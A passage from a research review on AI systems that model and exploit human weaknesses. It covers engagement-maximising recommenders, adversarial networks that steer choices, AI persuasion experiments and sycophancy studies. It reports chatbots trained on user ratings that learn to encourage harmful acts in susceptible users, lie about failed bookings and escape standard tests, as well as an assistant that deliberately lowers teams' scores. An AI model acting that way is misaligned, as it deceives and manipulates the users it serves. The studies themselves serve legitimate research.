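A recommender that maximizes full watches picks B. Matching Alice's weaknesses more closely increases full watches as much as matching her tastes more closely, but only matching her tastes benefits her.

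Gorman and Armstrong ran five recommenders on 150 simulated users. Four of them try to maximize the number of videos watched to the end and differ only in what they know at the start: nothing, the user's preferences, her weaknesses, or both. To learn the rest, a recommender generates 1,000 imaginary users and gives more weight to those who would have watched and rejected the same videos as the user it is serving. The fifth recommender always picks the video closest to the user's preferences.

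Users finished 77 percent of the videos from the recommender with full knowledge, at an average benefit of about −2.4. They finished only 46 percent from the one that served their preferences, but gained about 3. For the recommender that began with no knowledge, the share of videos finished started below 40 percent and slowly rose. Knowing only preferences and knowing only weaknesses led to equally many full watches but different benefits. The system that knew preferences did the least harm at first, but its recommendations got worse for users as it learned their weaknesses. The system that knew weaknesses recommended the most harmful videos at first and improved as it learned what users liked. The average benefit from all of these systems moved towards −2.4.

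Another version learned much faster. Real sites record when a user stops watching, and a person with that record might guess that she stopped at the point she liked least. Gorman and Armstrong simulated this kind of guess by revealing one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, to the recommender whenever she rejected a video. This version soon overtook those given only her preferences or only her weaknesses, and it performed almost as well as the one given both.

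### How much the assumptions decide

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system to know people's irrationalities than their values, however powerful the system is. They argue that a recommender that knows only what a user wants has to offer something of value, while one that knows only the user's weaknesses can influence the user only by exploiting them.

The simulation illustrates this argument but is not independent evidence for it. Preferences and weaknesses affect watching in exactly the same way in the simulation, and Gorman and Armstrong decided that only preferences would count towards the user's benefit. Swapping the labels would have swapped the results. On a real site, weaknesses could have a much larger or smaller effect on watching than preferences. Gorman and Armstrong point out that exploiting weaknesses could also do direct harm, for example by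 distorting what people want or making them feel used.

Whether users end up worse off than with no recommender also depends on the chosen numbers. A 77 percent chance of a full watch corresponds to a total squared distance of about 0.26. Half of that, 0.13, should come from preferences, which gives a benefit of −3 per finished video and about −2.3 per day, close to the published figure. If a video were worth watching up to a squared distance of 0.15 instead of 0.10, the same recommendations would leave users about 1.5 per day better off than with no recommender. A larger catalogue would have a similar effect, because it would more often contain a video that fits both the user's tastes and her weaknesses. By a rough calculation, 32,000 videos would halve the squared distances. The recommender that serves preferences would still be better for users with the higher threshold, and probably with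 the larger catalogue.

The recommender's goal made the largest difference to the results. The recommender that served preferences and the one that scored −2.4 could both use the user's exact preferences, yet their benefits differed by more than 5. Withholding users' weaknesses from a watch-maximizing system only delayed the harm, since the system could learn them from what users finished.

Knowing a user's weaknesses could help a recommender that aims to benefit the user. Suppose a third video, C, suits Alice almost as well as A (d_R² = 0.06) and has the cliffhangers that hold her attention (d_p² = 0.10). She would finish it 85 percent of the time, for an expected benefit of 3.4, compared with 2.6 for A. A recommender that knows only her preferences would pick A, while one that also knows her weaknesses and aims to benefit her would pick C. Gorman and Armstrong did not simulate such a system,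 so their claim that knowing weaknesses is worse for every kind of AI system goes further than their results.

In a field experiment, Zhao and colleagues compared clicks with people's ratings and found "negative engagement", clicks that people made because they could not find what they were looking for. Maximizing engagement would have harmed users, because a system that treated every click as a success would have encouraged more of these clicks.

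### Steering choices in the laboratory

The designers of the simulated recommender gave it a list of possible weaknesses. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether a network could use only records of people's choices to find ways to steer them.

The researchers first trained a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past events from one step to the next, to predict each person's next choice in an ordinary version of a task. This network was tiny, with at most ten units. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had developed the method in *Models that learn how humans learn* to study decisions by people with and without depression. The researchers then used the trained network as a simulated person and trained a second network, the *adversary*, against it by reinforcement learning. They rewarded the adversary whenever the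 simulated person did what they had chosen as the target. Finally, they tested the adversary on real people. In two of the three tasks, it could adapt to what each person did.

In the first task, people chose between two squares 100 times and saw a smiley face when they won a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so neither was better overall. After training on 484 people's choices, it got 157 new participants to choose the target square 70 percent of the time.

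It did so largely by placing rewards on the other square once a person had settled on the target and was unlikely to find them. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once and go straight back if they found no reward, so the adversary put a reward there on the next round.

These tactics depended on how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and then swapped the two adversaries' opponents. The table shows how often each simulated opponent chose the target.

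| Adversary trained against | Simulated people | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| A network that imitates people | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| A network that imitates Q-learning | 58.1% | 73.4% |

An adversary with the wrong model of its opponent therefore lost most of its influence. That loss was much larger than the drop from 76.4 percent with simulated people to 70 percent with real people.

The second task asked people to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols, and it received no information about the individual. It spread the rare symbols across the session but put more near the end, when people made more mistakes. Participants made 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

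The third was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them with the adversary. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments, and returned nothing in the last round. As with the recommenders, the effect on people depended on the goal. Another adversary, trained on the same simulated people to make both players' earnings equal, left a smaller gap between them than either the first adversary or random repayments did.

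None of these adversaries had a list of biases, so a system can take advantage of a weakness without representing it as one. Dezfouli and colleagues describe the tendencies that the adversaries exploited as "distilled, implicit generalizations" of the biases that psychologists have named, but leave studying the connection to later research.

A recommender may not need a detailed model either. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* had proposed the two-option task as a competition, and Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning algorithm in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They built it by hand around the idea that people like regularity. If a participant keeps choosing the target, rewards arrive there in a pattern she can follow, with gradually longer gaps. If she tries the other option, the pattern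 stops until she returns. Participants chose the target 69.8 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as with Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary. People who divided their choices fairly evenly collected an average of 28 rewards, while those who favored one side collected 24.6.

Researchers draw different lessons from this competition. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* presents it as a test of whether mathematical models of choice steer people better than qualitative psychological principles do. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* reports that such models can be more effective than intuition. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues see their victory as support for qualitative ideas. These conclusions can both be right, because mathematical models could beat many intuitive designs and still lose to an unusually good one.

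A learned model did better than a hand-written one in *Learning to Lie* (2025), where an AI assistant advised teams of people honestly for ten rounds and then tried to lower their scores for fifteen. An assistant that used a model learned from data significantly reduced the scores of 13 teams. An assistant that used a hand-written cognitive model did less damage to 12 other teams, and the effect could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). The comparison involves few teams and only one cognitive model, and a better cognitive model might have done as well as the learned one.

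### A definition of manipulation

Steering someone is not always wrong. A friend who recommends a good film also changes what Alice does that evening. The test for manipulation that Armstrong and Mindermann suggest, whether a system pushes a person towards situations where her own actions serve her preferences badly, leaves room for legitimate influence such as an informative advertisement. In an appendix, they make the test precise by measuring the regret of the system's action a:

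regret of a = (highest V over all the system's actions) − V(a)

V(a) measures how well things go for Alice, by her own reward function, after the system takes action a and she responds in her usual way. If the recommender can offer only videos A and B, offering A gives her an expected benefit of 2.6 and offering B gives −14.1. Offering B therefore has a regret of 16.7, and offering A has none.

Whether a recommender's offers count as manipulating Alice depends on which reward function an observer attributes to her, and her behaviour alone cannot determine that. If the observer attributes the greedy planner's reward function to her, nothing the recommender offers could count as manipulation.

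There is also no natural zero point. If the system could make Alice perfectly rational and doesn't, she is left with avoidable regret, and Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this too counts as overriding her. They acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". Because the definition depends only on outcomes, it would not count secretly steering Alice to excellent videos as overriding her, but it could count bad advice given openly and by mistake.

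A system that tries to serve people's preferences could have a reason to override them. Suppose Alice can achieve a value of 10 by acting on her own preferences. The system could instead give her new preferences that are very easy to satisfy. She would then achieve 9.5 by her original preferences and 100 by the new ones. If the system assigns even a 1 percent probability to the new preferences being her real ones, changing her has an expected value of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, and looks better than leaving her alone. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a person isn't fully rational, the system always gains by taking over her decisions, if only to carry out her own wishes more competently. They call this the darker side of an argument by Milli and colleagues that a helpful robot should not always obey an irrational person.

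### Whether AI systems should model people at all

One response to these risks is to build AI systems that contain as little information about people as possible. Kumar and Garrabrant argue for more research on this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models*. They are concerned with future, generally capable systems, and with models of people's values and judgement as well as their weaknesses.

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly argue that people can check an AI system's work less reliably when the system has a model of them. Suppose a system designs transport networks for a new city, half of its plans are good, and a good plan passes human inspection 90 percent of the time. If the system has no model of the inspectors, perhaps 10 percent of the bad plans pass, and a plan that passes has a 90 percent chance of being good. If it has learned what inspectors like, perhaps 60 percent of the bad plans pass,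 and that chance falls to 60 percent. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. Leaving out the model of people doesn't remove the problem completely, because developers who keep rejecting and repairing systems will eventually select one whose faults they miss, but Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker.

They also worry that a small programming error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them, because "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." The simulated recommenders fit this description. When a recommender has full knowledge of the user, changing only its goal turns a gain of 3 into a loss of 2.4. An error in a system that knows nothing about people would probably be less harmful.

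Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their arguments decisive, and they list several difficulties. People have to tell a system what they want, which is hard to do without letting it learn about them. Even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever wrote it. A system trained in a computer-generated world might avoid learning much about people, but one trained on human text and video is much less likely to. Developers of today's language models have largely taken the second approach.

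*Human bias in algorithm design* (Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2023) argues that recommenders contain too little psychology. Morewedge and colleagues say that every algorithm that learns from users relies on an assumption about why they act as they do. Designers usually assume that people choose what they prefer and that getting it is good for them. An algorithm built on this assumption learns people's "wants" but misses their "shoulds", because it observes them when they choose and not when they plan or look back. For example, they say that Netflix users fill their watch lists with highbrow films and then stream the lowbrow ones that the site recommends.

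The same assumption can lead an algorithm to attribute a choice to people's preferences when it was due to how the choice was set up. People save more for retirement when the money comes out of future pay rises than when it comes out of their present income. An algorithm trained on the first group would infer that people like saving, while one trained on the second would infer that they don't.

Morewedge and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards, the users spent 22 percent less time on Facebook than before and reported greater well-being. Part of their earlier use was therefore probably habit, which an algorithm trained on that use would have counted as a preference. The users gave up all of Facebook, so the experiment doesn't show which recommendations they would have been better off without.

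They propose that designers observe users over longer periods, run experiments that separate habits from preferences, and combine what people do with what they say they want. What people say is not enough on its own, because they often can't explain their choices. An audit they cite suggests that the type of behaviour also matters. Recommendations that a Facebook algorithm based on what users read in their newsfeeds showed more bias against other social groups than recommendations based on whom they had added as friends, which is usually a more considered choice.

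The two positions suit different tasks, so they conflict less than they seem to. Kumar and Garrabrant's proposal is most practical for work such as proving theorems, where a system can succeed without data about people. A recommender learns from people's behaviour, so its designers cannot keep users' weaknesses out of the data. If they don't model bias, the system treats Alice's inability to turn off video B as a preference for it and recommends more videos like it. Gorman and Armstrong advise teaching AI systems values directly instead of deriving them from behaviour and a model of biases, but this would avoid the problem only if designers had another reliable source for those values.

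Detecting covert steering may also require a model of the people it affects. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues used a four-unit network to study two of the tasks from Dezfouli and colleagues. They report that people's behaviour before the steering began predicted how susceptible they would be, with an absolute correlation of 0.60, and that 36 percent of people resisted. They propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and look for unusual changes in how the user responds when a choice goes unrewarded. The auditors would also learn which users are easiest to steer.

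## Whether chatbots that influence people rely on a detailed model of them

The adversary that steered people's choices between two squares had trained against a simulated person, a neural network with at most ten units. A chatbot has learned far more about people than that network had, and a conversation gives it more ways to influence them. It could use a detailed model of the person it is talking to, but it may also be able to influence them without one.

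A chatbot that talks Alice into ordering a salad may have used something it knows about her, such as the regret she mentioned after yesterday's doughnut. It may have used a method that works on people in general, such as asking her to order a day ahead. Or it may have given her thirty reasons in the time a colleague would need to give three. Knowledge of the individual, knowledge of people in general and volume of argument could each have persuaded her, so an experiment has to vary them separately to show which one mattered.

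### Learning from simulated users' ratings

Developers can train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which cost nothing to collect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a model might learn from such ratings. The users were all simulated, most of them by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that also gave the ratings. Another copy of the model was the chatbot in training. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on the ratings with KTO, the method based on prospect theory.

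| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rates support highly | To encourage it |
| Booking | A booking tool fails, which the user cannot see | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure about trying something harmful, and gives better ratings after trying it | To leave out the risks |
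| Politics | The user's question reveals an opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds, although the chatbot had already gone through safety training.

In these tests, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded the harmful reply. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy test with a mix of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to advise the others properly. Each user had a short background, which implied that susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When the researchers changed only these traits in an otherwise almost identical case, the reply changed too. They report that the exact cue does not matter, and that the result holds even if the text doesn't describe the users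 as gullible.

Training on user approval favours a chatbot that can tell susceptible users from others. Suppose that 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and 98 approve only of sound advice. A chatbot that always gives sound advice gets 98 approvals, while one that can tell the two groups apart gets 100. The second chatbot uses knowledge of the individual, but it only needs to know which group the user belongs to, not why someone is susceptible or how strongly. The amount of argument is unlikely to explain the result, because each therapy conversation in the experiment consisted of a single exchange. It remains unknown how many real users would reward such encouragement, and how clearly their messages would identify them.

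The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Williams and colleagues also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to question whether the user really wanted to travel. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the harmful training. They stayed the same when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, presumably because the test questions lacked the cue that triggered the behaviour.

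### Debates with and without personal data

Early experiments with real people suggested that knowing the individual helps a chatbot influence them. In studies with 1,788 participants, Matz, Teeny and colleagues found that messages personalized by ChatGPT were more influential than non-personalized ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, 2024).

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people in 600 ten-minute online debates. Each participant argued an assigned side against another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The table shows how much each kind of opponent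 changed the odds that a participant would agree more with the opponent's side, compared with a human opponent without personal data.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person with personal data | −16% | −42% to +23% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | −16% to +77% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | +26% to +161% |

Only GPT-4 with personal data clearly beat the human opponents. Its advantage over GPT-4 without the data was 48.7 percent, with an interval from −2.9 to +127.6 percent (P = 0.07), so personal data may have helped a lot or not at all. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gave these figures after fixing a calculation error in the original article, which had reported the advantage as significant. The experiment had only 150 debates in each of its four main conditions.

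The debates provide evidence against the idea that GPT-4 persuaded people by writing more. Salvi and colleagues told it to write only one or two sentences at each stage, and the human debaters wrote more. GPT-4's style was much the same with or without personal data, and it relied heavily on logic and facts in both cases. If the data helped, they probably did so by affecting which arguments it chose.

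*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports mixed results on personalization. It notes that a persuader with personal data has strictly more options than one without, so the useful questions are which kind of personalization works best and how much it helps.

### Scale, training, facts and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger project, measured how much personalization adds to a chatbot's persuasiveness and compared it with other methods. The project included three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a chatbot instructed to persuade them. The researchers compared these participants' opinions with those of people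 who had no persuasive conversation.

| Change to the chatbot | Extra shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the original training | +1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 |
| Replies chosen by a reward model for persuasion, in open models | +2.3 |
| The same, in companies' own models | +0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
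| Personal data | +0.4 |

The researchers tried three ways of using personal data. They put the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included these and nine demographic and political details, and trained a reward model with all this information. None of the methods added more than one point. The average benefit was 0.4 points (interval 0.2 to 0.6), so knowing about the individual helped a little. The profiles contained opinions and background facts but didn't measure how someone discounts the future or reacts to losses, so a more detailed psychological profile might help more.

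The chatbot could also learn about a person during the conversation. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. Some of this difference may come from the chatbot answering the participant's own objections, which uses knowledge of the individual. But a conversation can also include more arguments than a short message.

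The best evidence that chatbots use knowledge of people in general comes from a reward model that Hackenburg and colleagues trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model had learned which replies tend to persuade, though this doesn't show that it understood why.

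Chatbots also tended to be more persuasive when they made more factual claims. The researchers gave the chatbots one of eight strategies and counted the claims that a fact-checker could verify. Using facts and evidence produced the most claims and the largest shift, 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Two strategies from research on persuasion, moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the bare instruction. Across the strategies, each additional claim went with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

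However, the number of claims probably explains little of the reward model's effect. In the open models, it added only 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.3 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. This calculation is rough because the 0.3 figure comes from comparing strategies, but it suggests that the reward model mostly picked better replies, not just ones with more claims.

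Accuracy also fell as the number of claims rose. Raters judged 81 percent of all claims accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 percent with other strategies to 62 percent when it was told to use facts. The false claims do not seem to explain why people were persuaded, because a large Llama model told to invent information made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The errors were more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

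### Debate champions and canvassers

If writing more makes a chatbot more persuasive, it should have an advantage over even the best human persuaders, who cannot type as fast. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours practising against the AI systems that had beaten them and seeing what those systems would have written in their place.

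| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The advantage also held when participants made a decision about real money. After a conversation about Save the Children, they could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

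Hackenburg and colleagues tested the role of volume by limiting how much and how fast the AI systems wrote. The systems normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. When the researchers held the systems to about 55 words and 92 seconds, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +1.6). Participants also rated the limited systems' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less, while their ratings of how well the system understood them fell only about half as much.

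This is strong evidence that volume explains why the AI systems were more persuasive than experts, but it leaves most of their persuasive effect unexplained. When limited to human length and speed, the systems kept roughly 70 percent of that effect and were about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. This may reflect good general knowledge of arguments and audiences.

It is also unclear whether the number of claims is what makes volume persuasive. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, that number predicted the size of the persuasive effect very well. But the slowed AI systems still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made only about 4.6, as implied by their reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 percent. The two groups were equally persuasive, so something other than the number of claims must have helped the debaters. Slowing the AI systems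 also gave participants more time to think of objections, which could explain some of the drop in persuasion.

None of these experiments varied what the AI systems knew about each person. The AI systems were significantly more persuasive than human persuaders in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups examined, so the same fact-heavy approach worked on most kinds of people. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect on opinions was no longer detectable, and neither the AI systems nor the canvassers affected a new donation.

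### What flattering chatbots do to users

A chatbot can also influence people by supporting a position they already hold, even if it has none of its own. Reward models give such agreement higher scores partly because raters prefer it. Agreeing with users requires little knowledge of them as individuals, because they usually state their position.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts about personal conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In 51 percent of cases on average, the models told the writer that he or she was not at fault. In a later experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering chatbot. On scales from 1 to 7, those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and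 were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship than those with the other chatbot.

These effects barely changed when the researchers accounted for participants' personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so the flattery does not seem to have depended on matching a particular type of person. The flattering chatbot also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, so it may have worked by omission. But the experiment compared two chatbots, so it cannot show whether the flattering one made people more certain or the other made them less certain.

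In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants ten of 30 decisions each, such as how much money to share with someone or how to invest. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one instructed to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Even so, the difference between the choices of people with opposite leanings shrank by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82 percent of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted that it would grow.

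The likely reason is that even a flattering chatbot gave people useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them significantly further apart than when people decided alone. The results suggest that the chatbot's general knowledge about the decisions outweighed its tendency to side with the user.

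The two projects also seem to disagree about whether people like flattery. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the flattering chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both findings can be true if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, people like some flattery but not more than current chatbots already provide.

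Agreement can mislead even a person who reasons perfectly from what she sees. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show this with Bayes' rule:

P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h)

Suppose Alice has to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers and has seen 2-4-6. She considers "even numbers going up by 2" and "any even numbers" equally likely, and suppose one in 20 sequences of even numbers goes up by 2. She tells the chatbot her guess, "going up by 2", and it offers 8-10-12. If she assumes that it picked a random example of the true rule, this sequence is 20 times as likely under her guess as under the alternative, so her confidence rises from 50 to 95 percent. But the chatbot picked the sequence because it fitted her guess, so she has learned nothing about which rule is right. Her only error is a false belief about how the chatbot chooses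 its examples.

Batista and Griffiths tested this by asking 557 people to find a rule, which was "any even numbers". Of those who saw random sequences that followed the rule, 29.5 percent found it. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences in its ordinary way, only 5.9 percent did, and their confidence rose about as much as that of people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Both groups went through the same number of rounds, so the amount of information cannot explain the difference. The chatbot did not need to know anything about a participant except the current guess. Only 14.1 percent of people who saw sequences chosen to contradict their guess found the rule, not significantly more than the 8.4 percent who saw confirming ones. This result fits the theory less well, because contradicting sequences should have helped a great deal.

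Ordinary chatbots therefore made people worse at finding the rule in the number game but better at Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. In the number game, the chatbot could contribute almost nothing except examples, so a biased choice of examples hurt people's performance a lot. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, it could also explain how to approach the decision.

People who notice flattery may still not resist it. In interviews for *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people commonly noticed that chatbots were sycophantic, but some were more motivated than others to counter this. Two said they always asked for alternatives or for the drawbacks of their ideas. Alice could protect herself similarly in the number game by asking for a sequence that follows the rule but doesn't fit her guess.

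### What a decisive experiment would vary

Researchers could separate the three explanations by having the same model talk to everyone and changing one thing at a time. To test whether knowledge of the individual matters, they could give the model a participant's own profile, a stranger's profile labelled as the participant's, or no profile. If the stranger's profile worked just as well as the real one, the participant's details would not have mattered. Some of the real profiles should include measured biases, such as a discount rate, to test whether a more detailed model of the person gives a chatbot more influence than a list of opinions and demographic labels.

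To test the effect of knowledge about people in general, researchers could give the model a fixed set of arguments and select from them either at random or with a reward model trained on other people's reactions. To test the effect of volume, they could vary the number of claims, the length of the messages and the delay between them independently, while keeping accuracy the same. The experiment would have to be large, because if personal data add only 0.4 points, a few hundred people per condition would probably be too few to detect the effect.

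Testing the effect of flattery requires a different comparison, because the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment both praised people more and gave them more one-sided arguments, and either could have changed their choices. Researchers could vary only the praise in one test and only which side the arguments support in another. They could also run these tests on real users who differ in how much they rely on chatbots, using low-stakes decisions. That would show whether the users Williams and colleagues simulated have real counterparts, and whether a chatbot can recognize such users from what they write.
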